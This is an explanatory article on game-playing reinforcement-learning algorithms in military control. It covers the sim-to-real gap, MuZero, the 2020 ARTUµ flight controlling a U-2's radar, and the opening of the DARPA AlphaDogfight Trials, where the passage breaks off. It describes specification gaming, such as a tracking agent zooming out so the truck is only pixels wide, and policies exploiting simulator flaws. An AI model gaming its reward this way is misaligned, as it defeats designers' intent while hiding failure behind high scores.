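# Game-playing algorithms in military control systems: what goes wrong between the simulator and the real aircraft

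## How game-playing programs learn, and why armed forces train them in simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many repetitions learns to choose the actions that earn the highest total score. The method became famous through games. In 2013, programs using it learned to play a handful of Atari video games, and by 2019 they had beaten the world's best Go players and top professionals at StarCraft II. Since 2020, armed forces and their research agencies have used the same family of algorithms to control military machines, including a spy plane's radar, a fighter jet and small drones.

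Nearly all of the learning took place in simulators. A simulator is software that computes how the aircraft moves, what its sensors read and what the opponent does after each action. Only the finished program went onto the real aircraft, and skills learned in a simulator do not always carry over.

### An agent, a truck and a score

In a simple example, a program flies an unmanned aircraft and works its camera to keep a moving truck in view. The program is the *agent*. The *state* is the full, true situation at one moment, including the position and speed of both vehicles, the wind, the fuel and the angle of the lens. The agent never has all of this information, a condition researchers call partial observability. It has only an *observation*, which is whatever the instruments deliver. When the truck passes behind a hill, for example, the camera image no longer shows it. An *action* is a command,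 such as banking left or zooming in. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the formula that calculates it. In this example, the formula might give one point for every second the truck is in frame and zero otherwise. The *policy* is the rule the agent learns for choosing an action in each situation it observes.

In most of these algorithms, the program observes its situation, acts on its current policy, receives a reward and the next observation, and repeats the cycle (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Its first commands are close to random. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for video games in which a neural network estimates the total reward likely to follow each available action. The algorithm compares an earlier estimate with a slightly better informed one,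 the reward that actually arrived plus the network's highest estimate for the next moment, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. Some moves stay random so that the agent keeps trying actions its estimates would rule out. Mnih and colleagues began with every move random and cut the share to one in ten over the first million frames.

The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

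$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over everything decided by chance, such as gusts and the driver's choices. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets discounting as assuming a fixed chance, 1 percent if γ is 0.99, that everything ends at the next step. Suppose γ is 0.99 per second and the flight has no set end. A policy that never loses the truck then scores 100. One that takes ten seconds to find the truck and never loses it afterward scores about 90, and one that holds it for the first minute and then loses it for good scores about 45. This single score has to reflect everything the designers want from the aircraft.

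### Opponents and predictions

A driver who wants to escape is harder to train against, because someone has to supply the driver's behavior, and a driver who follows a script soon becomes predictable. In a symmetrical contest such as Go or a dogfight, self-play offers a way around this. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves along with the learner, so no human teacher has to keep up.

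In self-play, an agent can overfit to its latest opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, a known problem that *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent might learn to play paper against a version that plays rock, then scissors against the version that plays paper. Each version beats the previous one, but the agent gets no better overall. The usual remedy is to keep a pool of old versions and draw opponents from it, choosing the harder ones more often.

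Algorithms also differ in whether they predict what will happen next. The Atari program of Mnih and colleagues was *model-free*, meaning that it learned which actions raise the score without learning to predict the next screen. A model-free agent following the truck acquires something like habits, such as swinging the camera left when the truck drifts left. A *model-based* agent can also predict what comes next, and it uses the predictions to compare plans. It might predict, for example, that the hill will hide the truck in eight seconds if the aircraft banks now, but that the view will stay clear if the aircraft waits. Such planning works well when the predictions are exact, as they are in chess. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) points out that when the agent has to learn its model from experience, errors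 may compound as it plans. A model learned inside a simulator will also reproduce whatever the simulator gets wrong.

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network design on seven Atari games, using only the screen image, the score and the list of possible moves. It beat all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. DeepMind then built AlphaGo, which combined deep reinforcement learning with tree search, a way of looking ahead through possible moves, and also learned from games played by human experts. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, when experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). In 2017, AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues,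 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). MuZero, in 2019, wasn't given the rules and learned its own model of what comes next. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

### What a game supplies and a battlefield does not

Silver and colleagues list everything AlphaZero knew about its games in advance, including perfect knowledge of the rules. The program used the rules to work out which position follows each move, when a game is over and who has won. No air force has such complete rules for combat, because a new missile or an unexpected jammer changes the results of an action.

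Rule changes that look minor to a person can cause serious problems for an agent. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, gives the example of OpenAI Five, a team of agents that won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games of Dota 2, a fantasy combat game. Every time the game's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model, because retraining it from scratch would have been prohibitively expensive.

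The score in a board game is exact. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The aircraft following the truck has several conflicting aims. It should keep the truck in view, stay out of missile range, save fuel and come home, and someone has to decide how many minutes of video a lost aircraft is worth. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists rewards that have several objectives or are poorly specified among nine challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use.

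Programs can also repeat games almost without limit and at almost no cost, and losing does no damage. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of Atari games in twelve hours, which would take more than ten years of continuous play at the console's own speed of 60 frames a second.

A game also limits the opponent to legal moves. Silver and colleagues set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so AlphaZero never had to handle one. The truck driver can leave the road, park among identical trucks, switch vehicles in a tunnel or call in someone armed with a missile. Scharre expects the brittleness of game-playing agents to be a major drawback in war because there is no fixed limit on what an enemy might do.

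The last difference is how much each side can see. Both Go players see the whole board, but poker players cannot see their opponents' cards and, as Zhang and colleagues note, must reason about probabilities and bluffs. Combat is much closer to poker, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say in a footnote that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information. The difference is one of degree, though, because StarCraft II and Dota 2 also hide part of the map.

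How much this matters depends on the military task. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) rated games and command-and-control processes on the same list of characteristics and found them very different. They concluded that the Air Force needs systems unlike those that developers have optimized for game play, and that robustness is among the most important qualities that game-playing systems lack. Their test cases were planning and coordination jobs: drawing up a master air attack plan, managing sensors, and recovering downed personnel.

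A duel between two aircraft is much closer to a game. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that their simulated dogfight suited reinforcement learning well because it had fixed rules, produced a true score at the end and ran much faster than real time. A real dogfight involves the same physics and two aircraft, but has few of these properties.

### The sim-to-real gap

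The sim-to-real gap of a policy is its expected reward in the simulator minus its expected reward on the real system:

$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

If the truck-following policy averages 90 in the simulator and 60 on the aircraft, the gap is 30. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls the absolute value of this difference the "performance gap" and reserves "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments. The sign matters here because a positive gap means that the simulator overestimated the policy's performance, which is the dangerous direction. The simulator average is usually known more precisely than the aircraft average, because a laboratory can rerun its simulator thousands of times overnight but can fly the aircraft only as often as its budget allows.

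Training searches for whatever scores highest, so it can reinforce behavior that exploits a simulator error as readily as a real skill. Small errors can therefore do more harm than a slight, random loss of performance. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform superbly in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies and corner cases. Mnih and colleagues mention an early case in Atari games, where an evolutionary method trained repeatedly on identical sequences produced strategies that exploited design flaws in several of the games. Feedback also amplifies any mismatch between the simulator and the aircraft, because a slightly wrong turn puts the aircraft in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next command is likely to be worse.

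The mismatches come from four places:

- Dynamics, meaning the physics of motion. A policy that learned to turn in smooth simulated air meets real turbulence, and the truck slides out of the frame.
- Sensing, or everything between the world and the observation. The simulated camera had a light, even sprinkling of noise, while the real one faces a low sun and shows nothing but glare for ten seconds at a stretch.
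- Delay and hardware. The simulated camera mount obeyed at once, so the policy swings the real one, which answers a fraction of a second late, past the truck and back again.
- The behavior of other actors. The simulated driver kept to the road at a steady speed, and the real driver stops under a bridge.

Sim-to-real gaps can also be classified in other ways. Aljalbout and colleagues place simulated human behavior under dynamics, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sorts the gaps by whether the action, the observation, the next state or the reward differs. For military uses, the other actors deserve a separate category because engineers cannot measure them as they measure a machine. To diagnose faulty dynamics, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses, which can also reveal a sluggish motor. Engineers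 cannot run this test on an enemy who has not fought yet. When the test reveals a fault in the simulated machine, they can correct the simulator. They can also use domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics, sensors and scenery during training so that the policy does not depend on one exact setting.

The safety mechanisms that make a test flight acceptable can widen the gap between the simulator and the real aircraft. Real machines have mechanisms that intervene when a command looks dangerous, but simulators often leave them out. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that a policy trained in such a simulator may fail to react properly when a safety mechanism intervenes.

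### The case for training in simulators anyway

Armed forces know about these problems but still train in simulators, and the amount of flying required is almost reason enough by itself. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes agents trained for two-against-two fighter combat beyond visual range at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica. One training run took 500,000 steps. If each step was one decision, held for about five seconds, a run comes to some 700 hours of engagements between four F-16s, most of them ending in a simulated death. The slowest algorithm needed about seven hours of computing per run. The researchers did forty such runs to compare four algorithms in two set-ups, with five repetitions of each combination.

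No air force could supply that experience from live flying. Dantas and colleagues write that interaction data from real aircraft are scarce, costly to gather and, in defense, often classified. Learning from human examples does not remove the need for a simulator. To teach an agent to copy a pilot's ground-attack maneuver, the same team used 30 recordings of the pilot flying it in a simulator.

Training in a simulator is also safer, because an agent has to fail many times before it learns, and a beginner's policy would destroy a real jet. Simulators can repeat conditions exactly, which real flights cannot, so a laboratory can put two versions of a policy through the same engagement, with the same gusts of wind, and see which does better. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*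 (2021) adds that, for work on command and control, game engines can represent a broad range of terrain and military assets and run battles faster than real time.

Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of the real world both unattainable and unnecessary, since a policy can transfer well if it tolerates the differences. Drones that learned in simulation, for example, have beaten human racing champions. So neither a simulator's low fidelity nor a high score in a good simulator shows whether a policy will work in the real world. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings of agents trained by Dantas and colleagues recognized mutual support and coordinated maneuvers from their own training. But the aircraft held a constant altitude, the opponents did not adapt, and everything ran in simulation. The researchers warn that the policy may have overfitted to a predictable adversary.

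### A wrong simulator and a wrong reward

When a machine trained in simulation does something its designers did not want, the fault may be in the simulator or in the reward. People often confuse these two faults, which need different fixes.

The simulator is wrong because it leaves out the delay in the camera mount. The policy scores 90 in the simulator and 60 in the air, so anyone who scores real flights can see the gap. Engineers measure the delay, add it to the simulator, and train the policy again.

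Even a flawless simulator would not correct a fault in the scoring formula, which gives one point for every second the truck is in frame. The agent may learn to climb, zoom all the way out and stay there, keeping the truck in the picture but only three pixels wide. The policy would do the same on the real aircraft and earn the same score, so there would be no sim-to-real gap, but the video would be useless. Somebody would have to look at the footage to find the problem, because the scores would stay high. Researchers call the agent's behavior specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what its designers meant.

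Combat agents present the same problem. Dantas and colleagues rewarded their fighters not for winning but for pointing at the enemy while the enemy pointed elsewhere, with a bonus for a speed advantage, on the theory that a pilot in that position usually wins. In early trials they had scored each aircraft separately, for instance for closing the distance to an opponent, and the two partners pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. They responded by scoring the team as a whole. These trials were informal and lacked a controlled comparison, but the researchers changed the reward and kept the same simulator.

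DeMay and colleagues explain why designers use reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for behavior that experts consider good. In a dogfight, the true score arrives only at the end, and an untrained program almost never wins, so it has little to learn from. Reward shaping speeds up learning, but it tends to encourage behavior that nobody intended. Writing a sound reward takes knowledge of both the task and the algorithm. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, another RAND study, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues caution that people new to the area may not recognize undesirable states and behaviors, and so cannot write a reward function that rules them out.

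The two faults can be hard to tell apart because the simulator computes the reward during training. *Physical AI* counts an "objective gap" as part of the reality gap and gives the example of a robot that must insert a part into a fixture. The simulator records a success once the part reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Asking whether the behavior would still earn its reward in a perfect simulator usually settles which fault is present. Here it would, because the robot would earn the reward before the part fell out, so the fault is in the reward.

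## A game algorithm in charge of a spy plane's radar: ARTUµ on the U-2, 2020

The U-2 is a high-altitude American spy plane that first flew in 1955. On December 15, 2020, a U-2 flew from Beale Air Force Base in California while a machine-learning program, ARTUµ, controlled its radar. According to the U.S. Air Force's official announcement, *AI Copilot*, artificial intelligence had never before flown as a working member of a military aircrew. The name combines R2-D2, the robot copilot in *Star Wars*, with µZero, another spelling of MuZero. The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a five-person unit at Beale, built the program in about a month, according to Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021). *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020) reported that DeepMind, which had made MuZero public, had no part in the work and learned of it from the press.

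Most of the public information comes from Air Force statements and from Will Roper, then the service's acquisition chief. He set the laboratory the challenge and described the result in two essays for *Popular Mechanics* and in a talk to reporters. Because he championed the project, his praise needs more support than his admissions do.

### How MuZero chooses an action

The Air Force has not published ARTUµ's design. To illustrate how MuZero works, imagine an agent that decides every ten seconds whether to sweep the ground for missile launchers or the sky for aircraft. Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero from three neural networks, which they write as functions:

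$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k,\, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k,\, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation network, h, turns the observations o into an internal state s⁰, a long list of numbers. For Atari games, its input was the last 32 screens and the accompanying actions. For the radar, it might be the last few minutes of radar returns. The dynamics network, g, takes an internal state and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next internal state. The prediction network, f, takes an internal state and estimates p, a probability for each action based on how promising it looks, and v, the total reward likely to follow.

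MuZero's training doesn't specify what an internal state should contain. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that the dynamics network learns only from errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies, and never has to predict the next observation. If a feature such as the shape of a coastline never affects the score in the simulator, the model can therefore ignore it, even if it would matter in a war.

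At each decision, MuZero uses the networks to build a tree of imagined futures. It makes many passes through the tree, starting from s⁰ each time, and at every branch it takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average result of earlier passes that took action a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(a) is the prediction network's probability for that action. N is the number of passes so far from this branch, n(a) is the number that took a, and c is about 1.25. When a pass reaches an action not yet tried at that point, MuZero runs g and f once, adds the new state to the tree and updates the averages along the path. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

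Suppose the prediction network assigns 0.8 to the ground and 0.2 to the sky. Of the first 16 passes, 14 swept the ground, with an average result of 0.50, and two swept the sky, with an average of 0.45. The formula gives 0.77 for the ground and 0.78 for the sky. The sky scores higher despite its lower average because few passes have tried it, so the next pass sweeps the sky. When the passes run out, MuZero favors the action tried in the most passes.

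In training, MuZero takes stretches of recorded play and runs its model forward five steps, using the actions the agent took. It then adjusts all three networks together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the actual rewards, the predicted values closer to the total rewards that followed, and the predicted probabilities closer to the share of search passes each action received. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so training on its results gives the next search a better guess to start from.

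### What the method takes for granted

The dynamics network predicts one next state for each state and action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance for later work, since chess and Go did not require it. A radar can sweep the same launcher twice, detect it the first time and miss it the second. MuZero's tree has no separate branches for finding a target and finding nothing, although a pilot would respond differently to each. The value estimate can average over the two results, but the search cannot plan a response to each. This is a serious limitation for a sensor, whose purpose is to inform the next decision. Stochastic MuZero, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the algorithm's descendants, handles chance, but it came out after the U-2 flight.

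MuZero also works best when the agent can see everything that matters. Its memory of past observations helps with an aircraft that the radar detected a minute ago and has since lost, but not with an aircraft the radar has never detected or a launcher crew that is hiding.

Training also requires a score, even if it arrives only at the end, as in board games. A simulator records the position of every launcher, so it can count the ones the program missed. In flight, the program gets no such count, so it cannot learn from the launchers it overlooks.

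DeepMind tested MuZero on the same games it had trained on, so its results in Go and Atari involve no sim-to-real gap. They show how well it learns an environment where it can practice without limit. The Air Force may have changed the algorithm to suit the radar. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Flies U-2 With A.I. Wingman* quotes Roper as writing that the laboratory had worked on "reconstructing" it, but the passage describes what the program should learn and gives no technical details.

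### Planning with a model that is slightly wrong

A search over a learned model can magnify the model's errors, because it picks the plan with the highest predicted total, and that total may be high partly because the model overestimates the plan. Suppose a hundred plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The plan that looks best will on average appear about 2.5 points better than it is. With ten plans, the overestimate would be about 1.5 points, so a wider search makes this problem worse. Errors also build up along each plan, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction.

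He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured these errors in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks were fully visible and free of chance, so they suited MuZero well. The models predicted the rewards of the agents' own behavior almost perfectly over short horizons, but the errors grew at longer ones. Predictions were also worse for actions the agents were unlikely to choose, because they had little experience of them. In the first two tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later.

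He and colleagues then tested how well the model supported planning by itself. They stopped using the prediction network to guide which actions to try and replaced its value estimates with random play inside the model. In the pole-balancing task, this search worked somewhat, but much less well than with the true rules. In the other two tasks it failed completely. Restoring the guidance on actions reduced the problem because it kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

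The complete MuZero still performed substantially better with its search than without it, but these results suggest a weakness in unfamiliar situations. If an enemy does something new and the right response is one the agent rarely tried in training, the learned policy steers the search away from that response, and the model may misjudge it even if the search considers it.

The benefit of searching longer depends on the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, the improvement leveled off at about 100 passes, presumably because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well with a single pass, which means following the prediction network without planning. ARTUµ might have flown this way, since Defense News reported that the U-2 had decades-old computers and that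 the laboratory had one processing board to work with. The Air Force has not said how much the program searched in flight.

The model that a program like ARTUµ learns can differ from the simulator, and the simulator can differ from reality. Training tends to correct the first kind of error, because a plan that relies on a mistake in the model fails when the agent tries it in the simulator, and the failure becomes training data. But a plan that relies on a mistake in the simulator succeeds there, so training reinforces it.

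### The flight of December 15, 2020

Breaking Defense reported that the flight lasted two and a half hours. The pilot was a major whom the Air Force identified only by the call sign Vudu. After takeoff, ARTUµ took control of the radar for a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. Its main job was to find enemy missile launchers, while Vudu flew the aircraft and watched for hostile planes. Both searches needed the same radar, so time spent on one was unavailable for the other.

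ARTUµ decided how to divide the radar's time, and Vudu could not override it. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020) quotes Roper's first essay on this. An Air Force spokesman, Josh Benedetti, told the *Washington Post* that the laboratory deliberately left out an override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment".

The laboratory ran ARTUµ inside a container, a sealed software package that can reach only the systems its designers connect to it. Roper compared the container to a breaker box that had switched off ARTUµ's access to other subsystems. He told reporters that ARTUµ had complete control of the radar and of navigation and "zero control of anything else", according to the transcript in the Defense Writers Group's *Dr Will Roper* (2020). The official announcement mentions "tactical navigation" and adds that the pilot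 flew the aircraft, so ARTUµ apparently influenced the route but did not operate the flight controls.

*AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications*, in Aviation Week, reported that the program did not control the U-2's other sensors. Kahn wrote that it did, but this does not fit Roper's description. The U-2 also carries passive receivers that pick up enemy radio and radar signals, which crews often use to decide where to point the radar. Aviation Week suggested that cutting ARTUµ off from these receivers may have reduced its performance, and that the Air Force cared more at this stage about winning the pilot's trust than about performance.

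Roper argued that this design turns a safety risk into a mission risk, which military commanders already know how to weigh. His argument works for a training flight, because a badly aimed radar cannot make the aircraft crash. In a war, though, the pilot's survival depends partly on using the radar to detect hostile planes. A program with no access to the flight controls could still get the U-2 shot down by pointing the radar at the ground for too long.

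The Air Force wrote that the flight matched ARTUµ against "another dynamic computer algorithm". Roper described the other side as a "fairly smart system" that tried to thwart the search for launchers. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, told Breaking Defense he suspected it was an established algorithm that searched for the same targets, as a benchmark. An opponent would test how ARTUµ performs against resistance, while a benchmark would show whether it finds more launchers than existing software. *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (U.S. Air Force, 2020), the base's account, supports Roper's description, saying that the pilot and the program achieved their objectives "against the dynamic algorithm". Aviation Week noted that the demonstration, unlike a real mission, included no enemy countermeasures designed to fool the AI.

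### A "mission commander" with a "very narrow" role

The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time* quotes Roper calling ARTUµ "the mission commander, the final decision authority on the human-machine team". The wing at Beale listed it as a pilot on the flight manifest. Vudu described the program more modestly to the *Washington Post*, saying that its role was "very narrow", though it performed its tasks well, and that for the most part he was "still very much the pilot in command".

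Roper's title refers to the finality of the program's authority, which, as Vudu's remark indicates, covered little. ARTUµ's documented authority was over the radar and some navigation, in a scenario people had written in advance. The word "commander" suggests broader judgment about a mission, such as whether its purpose still justifies the danger.

Critics objected more to the algorithm having the final say than to how much it controlled. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the group Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that the reconnaissance in the exercise had helped to select targets for a missile strike. He considered it only a small step from there to letting software direct lethal action. Roper had written that the Air Force was not ready for fully autonomous aircraft because an enemy could too easily trick current AI. He also told reporters that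 it was "too fragile" to take over completely when an adversary might be interfering with it.

### What the Air Force did not publish

Sources differ on how much simulated training ARTUµ received. The official announcement gives more than half a million "computer simulated training iterations". Roper's second essay, which ELE Times reposted as *The Air Force Flew an AI Copilot on a U-2*, gives a million simulated missions and puts the retraining at under five weeks. An iteration may not be the same as a mission, and no public statement reconciles the two numbers. A million missions in five weeks would average one every three seconds, which is plausible for simulators running in parallel. Neither figure measures how much the missions varied, and the program would learn little about other scenarios from a million near-copies of one.

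The War Zone pointed out that the U-2 does not normally carry a traditional radar for detecting other aircraft. It suggested that recent versions of ASARS-2, an imaging radar with two sideways-looking antennas, might be able to do the job. Aviation Week named Raytheon's ASARS as the radar in the test but did not discuss this problem. If the real radar is worse at finding aircraft than the simulated one, a policy trained in simulation will give the wrong weight to searching for them. The announcement also does not specify whether the launchers were physical objects on the ground or targets that a computer inserted into the data. If they were inserted, the flight would have tested the software and its teamwork with the pilot, but would have shown little about the difference between simulated and real radar returns.

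The Air Force published no performance data, though Roper said that ARTUµ "did very well" and worked faster than people can. To check this, an outsider would need to know how many launchers it found and missed, how often it raised a false alarm, and how long it left the sky unwatched. The same numbers for a pilot working alone, or for a fixed timetable that split the radar's time evenly, would show whether the learning had helped. Gunzinger said the announcement gave too little information to judge what limits the Air Force had placed on the AI. Some of the missing information may be secret, since Intelligent Aerospace (2020) reported that the program's exact purpose was classified. Booz Allen, a contractor whose developers worked in the laboratory, calls the algorithm a "proof-of-concept" and the mission "notional" in *AI enhances decision making in US military aircraft*.

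The flight showed that a small team could put a learned program on an old aircraft and give it control of a sensor without endangering the flight. It was one flight in one scenario and provides almost no evidence about how well the program would find launchers that a real enemy was hiding.

### A wrong lesson and a missing opponent

In his second essay, Roper describes the task as a game, with finding targets as the reward and missing them or losing the aircraft as the penalty. ARTUµ began without common sense about war and tried tactics that no human would. For example, it treated enemy air defenses as a threat to enemy aircraft as well as American ones. A U-2 operating on that assumption might fly toward enemy missiles to escape enemy fighters. Training corrected the mistake because the simulated air defenses did not fire when their own side's aircraft came near.

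Roper tells the story as an example of learning the hard way, but it also shows how much ARTUµ's tactics depend on the simulator. If the simulator's programmers had written air defenses that fired at any aircraft in range, the tactic would have worked and ARTUµ would have kept it. Anyone reviewing the program's behavior would probably have noticed that mistake. A subtler one, such as an enemy radar that takes a few seconds too long to switch on, could produce a tactic that looks sensible to everyone.

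Roper also acknowledged in the essay that there was no "enemy Artuµ" to train against. MuZero became superhuman at board games through self-play, and Roper wanted the same for ARTUµ. But a U-2 looking for launchers and an enemy trying to hide them have different jobs, so a copy of ARTUµ could not play the other side. The laboratory would have had to train a second agent with its own rewards, and it had not done so before the first flight.

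He also doubted that self-play could ever cover war as a whole. He told the reporters that the rules of chess, Go and simulated dogfights are fairly well understood, but that an algorithm would find it very hard to work out the rules of a conflict between two large militaries. He expected an enemy to find many opportunities to exploit this.

### An illustration: dividing the radar's time

A simple calculation shows how one wrong number in a simulator can change a policy. All the figures here are invented, and ARTUµ's actual reward function is not public. Let x be the share of radar time the agent spends on launchers, with the rest spent watching for aircraft. The agent earns up to one point for finding the launchers and loses w = 5 points if an enemy shoots it down. The chance that a hostile aircraft appears is q. The average score is

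$$V(x) = \left(1 - e^{-2x}\right) - w\,q\,e^{-2(1-x)}$$

The first term is the chance of finding the launchers, which rises with x but ever more slowly. In the second term, the exponential is the chance that the agent fails to notice a threat in time, which also rises with x. The best split is the point where a little more time on launchers gains exactly as much as it costs:

$$x^{*} = \frac{2 - \ln(wq)}{4}$$

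If a hostile aircraft appears in one out of ten simulated missions (q = 0.1), the agent learns to spend 67 percent of its time on launchers. If one appears in half of real missions, the agent should spend 27 percent. The table gives the score for both splits and for a compromise between them.

| Share of time on launchers | Score if q = 0.1 | Score if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (best for q = 0.1) | 0.48 | −0.56 |
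| 40% (compromise) | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 27% (best for q = 0.5) | 0.30 | −0.16 |

The agent from the simulator has an expected score of 0.48 there but scores −0.56 in the more dangerous real world, a sim-to-real gap of 1.04. Even a perfect agent would score only −0.16 in reality, so 0.64 of the gap comes from the added danger and 0.40 from dividing the time badly. The chance of being shot down rises from about 5 percent in the simulator to 26 percent in reality. The right division of time would have kept it to about 12 percent.

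More training in the same simulator would not help. A million missions with q = 0.1 would only bring the agent closer to 67 percent, which is optimal for that value of q but not for real missions. If hostile aircraft appeared in fewer than about one simulated mission in 37, the best policy in the simulator would be never to point the radar at the sky.

Domain randomization helps here. If half the simulated missions have q = 0.1 and half have q = 0.5, and the agent cannot tell which kind it is in, it learns the 40 percent split. This lowers its score by 0.08 points in the safer world and raises it by 0.36 in the more dangerous one. The designers would still have to suspect that q might be as high as 0.5.

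In this formula, only the product of w and q affects the best split, so it can be hard to tell a wrong simulator from a wrong reward. An agent would spend too long on launchers if it underestimated the threat (q), but also if its designers gave too little weight to losing the aircraft and its pilot (w). A test flight over California cannot establish q either, because the people who write the scenario decide whether a hostile aircraft appears.

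### The planned electronic-warfare version

Roper announced in his second essay that ARTUµ's next assignment would include electronic warfare, which involves jamming and deceiving radars and radios. The laboratory planned to build the missing opponent, which he nicknamed Cetuµ, and to train the two agents against each other in millions of runs, one learning to sense and the other to jam. This would have addressed the weakness he had admitted, at least for the kinds of jamming the simulator could represent. But it would also have made it far more important that the simulator model radio signals accurately, since both agents could learn tricks that work only in simulation.

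Before leaving office on January 20, 2021, Roper told Defense News that ARTUµ had a good chance of entering operations "by maybe the summer of this year". The Air Force first had to work out how to certify it for use outside a test. Roper had also talked of letting hackers attack the program at the DEF CON security conference to find out how to beat it.

No later ARTUµ flight, electronic-warfare version or operational use appears to have become public. *Air & Space Forces Magazine*'s page for ARTUµ coverage lists only one story, Everstine's *U-2 Flies with Artificial Intelligence as Its Co-Pilot* (2020). The laboratory did publicize another project, which Air Combat Command presented as the first flight of software from Platform One, an Air Force development service, on a major operational aircraft. Work on ARTUµ may have continued in secret. When Defense News asked in the winter of 2020–21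 what the laboratory was building next, both Roper and the laboratory's head, Major Ray Tierney, declined to say.

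## Five wins to none in a simulated dogfight: the AlphaDogfight Trials, 2019–2020

ARTUµ had no opponent to train against, but in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, both sides have the same job, so an agent can train by self-play. In 2019 and 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held a contest for dogfighting agents called the AlphaDogfight Trials. On the final day, August 20, 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an Air Force F-16 instructor pilot in all five of their simulated fights. Heron had 30 employees, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020).

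The contest was preparation for Air Combat Evolution, a larger program in which DARPA planned to fly such agents on full-size aircraft. DARPA picked dogfighting partly because it resembles a game. Tim Grayson, who headed the responsible DARPA office, explained in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that the agency saw it as a "closed-world problem", one with fixed limits that suits a learning algorithm.

### The arena and the contest

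DeMay and colleagues built the arena at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory on JSBSim, open-source software that computes an aircraft's motion from the forces acting on it. JSBSim's F-16 accepted the real jet's main control inputs (aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle) up to 50 times per simulated second. Each aircraft started with a health of 1, and an agent won when its opponent's health reached zero. An agent also lost if its aircraft dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor pilots call the hard deck. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

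The laboratory wrote practice opponents at four levels of skill. Zombie flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Rosie made small changes in altitude and speed on a timer. Bud FSM recognized the state of the fight and chose a scripted response. AlphaMav0 learned by self-play.

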